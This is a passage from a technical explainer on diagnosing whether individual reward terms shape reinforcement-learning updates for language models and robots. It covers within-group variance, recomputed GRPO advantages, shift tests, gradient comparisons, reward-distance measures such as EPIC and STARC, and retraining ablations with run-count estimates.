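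A reward term that varies within a group can affect the update without teaching the policy anything. A reward set by a coin toss, for example, varies within most groups but has no connection to the response. A short log can also miss variation that does occur. If 1% of responses earn a bonus, 92% of groups of eight will show no variation in it, and a log of 20 groups has a 20% chance of containing no response that earned it.

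A log can also come from too late in training to show whether a term shaped behavior earlier. A format reward that every response now earns has no within-group variance, but it may have had some while the model was learning the format. Mahrooghi and colleagues' result about constant components applies only once those components become constant, so one should repeat the split on logs from several points in training, including the beginning.

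Two projects from 2026 monitor the within-group variance of the total reward during training. Liu and colleagues define η as the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group. They give partial credit for sub-questions to raise η, since responses with wrong final answers can still differ in how many sub-questions they solved. One can also compute η for each term separately. In the table, it is 100% for correctness, 50% for the format reward and 0% for the bonus.

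In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) used reward variance to choose training prompts. They had noticed that agents trained to act over several turns can undergo what they call template collapse, in which the reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the prompt. To find out why, they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The part of the gradient that comes from the reward grew with the variance, while the part from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus stayed the same. The KL and entropy terms therefore dominate on low-variance prompts, and they push in the same way regardless of the prompt. To fix this, the researchers ranked the prompts by variance and kept the top ones until they accounted for a set fraction of the batch's total variance. This improved task performance and made the reasoning depend more on the prompt.

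A prompt-only bonus can't affect this selection, because it doesn't change the variance within a prompt. A prompt weight can affect it, even though GRPO cancels the weight in the advantages. Prompts A and B both have a correctness variance of 0.1875, so a filter that keeps 80% of the total variance keeps both. If a designer triples B's rewards, B's variance becomes nine times as large and makes up 90% of the total. The filter then drops A, so the policy trains only on B, even though B's GRPO advantages haven't changed.

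### Recomputing the advantages

One can calculate the advantages from the same logs with and without the term, using the trainer's own normalization code. If no advantage changes, the reward part of the GRPO gradient doesn't change either, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows. One has to compare the advantages response by response, because their average in a group is zero with or without the term.

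The recalculation can reveal that an advantage changes sign. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that the other terms in a combined reward can give a correct answer a negative advantage. For example, suppose a group of four responses has correctness rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and every response except the first, which is correct but long, earns a brevity bonus of 0.8.

| Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage with the bonus | Without the bonus |
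|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1.0 | −0.77 | +0.58 |
| Correct, short (two) | 1.8 | +0.99 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, short | 0.8 | −1.21 | −1.73 |

With the bonus, training discourages the long correct answer, which it would otherwise encourage. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much the designer cares about length, but the designer should know about it.

Recomputing also catches terms that affect the advantages without varying. In the second stage of their method, Liu and colleagues use a model to score the quality of the reasoning and multiply this score by a gate, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose four wrong answers have quality scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The gate is 0 for all four, so it would appear inert in the variance split. But without the gate, the rewards would be the quality scores instead of zeros, and the GRPO advantages would change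 from zero to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The policy would then learn to write wrong answers with reasoning that scores well. To remove a gate or any other factor in a product, one has to set it to 1, because setting it to 0, as one would for a term in a sum, would also remove everything it multiplies.

PPO needs more care because the critic has also been learning to predict the term. If the critic has fully learned a bonus of 2, deleting the bonus from only the logged rewards lowers every response's advantage by 2 (with γ = λ = 1). This drop is an artifact, since a critic trained without the bonus would have predicted 2 less. A fair comparison must also remove the term's contribution to the critic's predictions, which is possible only if the critic predicts each term separately.

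### Component influence

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built critics of this kind for simulated robots and vehicles. Each critic has one output per reward component. Output Q_i(s, a) predicts the future reward from component i if the agent takes action a in state s. The weighted sum of the outputs is the usual Q, which trains the policy.

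They define the influence of component i as

λ · ‖ ∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_without i(s, a) ‖,

where a is the policy's chosen action, λ is a step size and the gradient shows how one would adjust the action to earn more. Since Q is a sum, the difference is simply the gradient of the component's own weighted prediction. A component that promises 100 points for every action has a gradient of zero and therefore no influence. One of the paper's illustrations shows a component that contributes a large value but hardly varies between actions.

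On Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a small spacecraft, the penalty for crashing had high influence early on and less later. The reward for landing successfully had little influence at first. Several components had little influence in any phase, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that these may be unnecessary or may need more attention.

The shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout. If they met the conditions of the 1999 theorem, each would have an exact Q_i of −Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so its influence would be zero. Either these terms don't meet the conditions or the critic predicts their Q_i badly.

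A reward term can also have low influence because the agent is training poorly. In a task where a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles, the reward for moving forward had little influence early on, while the penalty for falling dominated, and many agents stood still. Starting the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raising it gradually to 1 led to more forward progress early in training. Deleting the forward reward because of its low influence would have removed the task's main objective.

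The metric requires that the reward be a sum of components and that a critic predict the value of each action. It describes only the current policy. Language models choose among discrete tokens, so one can't take a gradient with respect to the action. The paper suggests measuring a change in action probabilities instead. If a whole response counts as one action, Q_i is the term's reward for that response, and the variance split already shows how much that reward varies.

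### Shifting the reward

The shift test checks the trainer rather than a particular reward term. One saves a checkpoint and a batch of responses, then runs the same update with and without an arbitrary number added to all rewards for each prompt. If the resulting parameters are identical, no prompt-only term of that kind affected the update. This tests in practice the invariance that Wu and colleagues define in their paper on P3O.

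The number has to differ between prompts, because subtracting the batch mean would cancel a shift shared by the whole batch but not a bonus that varies with prompt difficulty. It also has to be added where the real terms enter the reward. If the trainer caps the total, a shift added after the cap won't reveal the cap's effect. It helps to try both positive and negative shifts, since a large negative number won't reach an upper cap.

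Rounding can cause a false alarm because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time. One should first run the unshifted update twice to see how far the results differ. Large shifts make rounding worse. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in training, 1,000 and 1,001 round to the same value, so adding 1,000 to rewards of 0 and 1 would erase the difference between them. Small whole-number shifts such as −2 and 3 avoid this.

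PPO will usually fail the test at the first update, because its critic hasn't been trained on the shifted rewards. One can add the same numbers to the critic's predictions and repeat the update. If the parameters then match, the critic's missing offset caused the whole difference. If they still differ, something else in the trainer depends on the level of the reward, such as a cap or a filter. Some of these mechanisms, such as a running average of past rewards, act with a delay, so the test is worth continuing for several updates. An invariant trainer with deterministic software should produce the same responses and parameters at every step.

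A failed shift test doesn't show that the term teaches the policy anything. The difference may be noise that averages out over many batches.

### Comparing gradients

To test whether a reward term pushes the policy in a consistent direction or only adds noise, one can compute the gradient with and without the term on many batches and average the difference. As the number of responses grows, the average shrinks towards zero if the term only adds noise, and settles at a nonzero value otherwise.

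In the one-logit example, the policy gives the good response probability 0.7 and the true gradient is 0.21. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of what an uncancelled constant of 5 adds to the gradient, both for responses from the policy itself and for responses from an older policy that gave both responses equal probability.

| Responses averaged | From the current policy | From the older policy |
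|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.23 | −1 ± 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.023 | −1 ± 0.025 |

The noise is still as large as the true gradient with 100 responses from the current policy, so one could easily infer an effect from a single comparison. The contribution is clearly negative with the older policy's responses, even in the smaller sample.

In a real network with billions of parameters, noise in every parameter adds to the length of an average difference, so the length is never exactly zero. A better measure is the dot product of the differences from two independent sets of batches. Independent noise averages to zero in this product, so on average the product equals the squared length of the steady part. One should also repeat the comparison after gradient clipping, because noise from a term can trigger the clipping and shrink the useful part of the update.

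The size of a gradient is a poor guide to its usefulness. Wang and colleagues prove that, with group centering alone, the size of the gradient from the reward is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this limit. In their measurements, prompts with almost no reward variance still produced substantial gradients with almost no useful signal.

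### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who study learned rewards have developed measures of how much two reward functions differ that deliberately ignore shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first of these, EPIC, to compare rewards without training a policy. EPIC first replaces each reward R with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

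where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. Adding a potential-based term to R doesn't change this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two results and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

If a response is a single decision with nothing after it, γ can be set to 0, and the expression becomes the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. GRPO centers rewards within a group in the same way. In the two-prompt batch, the correlation between correctness alone and correctness plus the difficulty bonus is exactly zero before centering, which would give a distance of 0.71, the same as for unrelated rewards. After centering, the two rewards are identical and the distance is 0.

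Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler measure that people had used informally, the correlation between total episode rewards. When episodes start in different states, shaping can change this correlation to any value. On a task where a point moves along a line, the distance based on this correlation was 0.56 for two equivalent rewards, while the EPIC distance was less than 0.001.

EPIC's result depends on which behavior the data cover. The researchers built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near a distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. On data from a randomly moving agent, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a learned reward that trained good policies, yet policies trained on Mirage did very badly. On data from a mixture of random and expert behavior, the distance was 0.397. Similarly, a term that rewards flattery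 looks harmless on a language model's logs if none of the logged responses contain that flattery.

Two later measures account for how actions lead from one state to the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduces DARD and criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on random pairs of states. These include impossible transitions unlike anything in a learned reward's training data, where its outputs may be meaningless. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance also guarantees that a policy optimized for one reward loses little under the other. One version replaces the reward with its expected advantage under a fixed policy, so it compares much the same quantity as the test that recomputes advantages.

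On 49,152 pairs of random rewards, this version's distance correlated at 0.86 with the reward lost by optimizing the wrong function, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. But estimates from samples can be far off. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for a random reward was 1.38. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 would have concluded that the shaping changed the task.

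These distances also ignore how training reaches its result. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC ignores scale and constant shifts as well as shaping. Under a KL penalty, however, scale changes the optimal policy. In the earlier KL example, doubling both rewards raises the good response's probability from 0.86 to 0.95, even though the EPIC distance between the original and doubled rewards is zero.

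The scale of the reward also affects how fast training can go. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem by Razin and colleagues that gives a minimum time for raising the expected reward by a fixed amount. This minimum time is proportional to the average within-prompt reward variance to the power −1/3, so dividing all rewards by 10 cuts the variance by a factor of 100 and makes the minimum time 4.6 times as long. A prompt-only term changes neither this variance nor the minimum time. It can still slow training through noise, which a distance between reward functions doesn't measure.

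Yang and colleagues use the theorem to speed up GRPO by spreading out the rewards in each group while keeping their average and order. If four equally likely responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, their method changes these to 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. The GRPO advantage of the second response rises from 0 to 0.94. So two sets of rewards can produce quite different updates even if they never rank two responses in opposite orders.

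### Retraining without the term

Only full training runs show how a term's effects accumulate. One can train several times with the term and several times without it, then compare the resulting policies on held-out problems. The comparison shouldn't use total reward, because it includes the term only in the runs trained with it.

The main difficulty is that runs with identical settings end up with different results. Verma gives a standard formula for the number of runs per version needed to detect a difference Δ:

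n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 5 percentage points, which is about what Verma measured, a 5-point difference requires 16 runs per version, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference almost 100. The variation between checkpoints of a single run isn't a substitute for σ, because those checkpoints share most of their history.

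Most researchers can't do that many runs, so they are likely to find no significant difference whether or not the term matters. With three runs per version and the same σ, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points on either side of the measured difference, so even a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a term that adds or removes 10 points of accuracy. A prompt-only term under GRPO is easier to check. With deterministic software and the same seed, runs with and without the term should be identical, so one pair is enough to reveal a leak.

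It helps to measure something the term directly targets. When Liu and colleagues added their second training stage, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose only from 65.86% to 66.35%, but responses became 16% shorter. The stage's reward includes a factor that favors fewer reasoning steps, which plausibly shortened the responses. The accuracy gain is too small to attribute to the reward. If σ were 5 points here too, confirming the gain would take over 1,600 runs per version. The comparison also mixes the effects of the new reward and additional training, because the second stage starts from the end of the first.

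Deleting a term removes both its variation within groups and its average level, and either could matter. To separate the two effects, one can run a third version that replaces each value of the term with its group average. In the earlier example, B's format rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 would all become 0.075. If this version behaves like the original, the variation within groups didn't matter. If it behaves differently from the version without the term, the level matters, perhaps through the critic or a cap.

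The starting point of the retraining also matters. Removing a format reward from the beginning tests whether the policy needs it to learn the format, while removing it at a late checkpoint tests only whether the policy needs it to keep using the format. If the policy still uses the required tags 500 steps after a late removal, the reward may still have taught it to use them.
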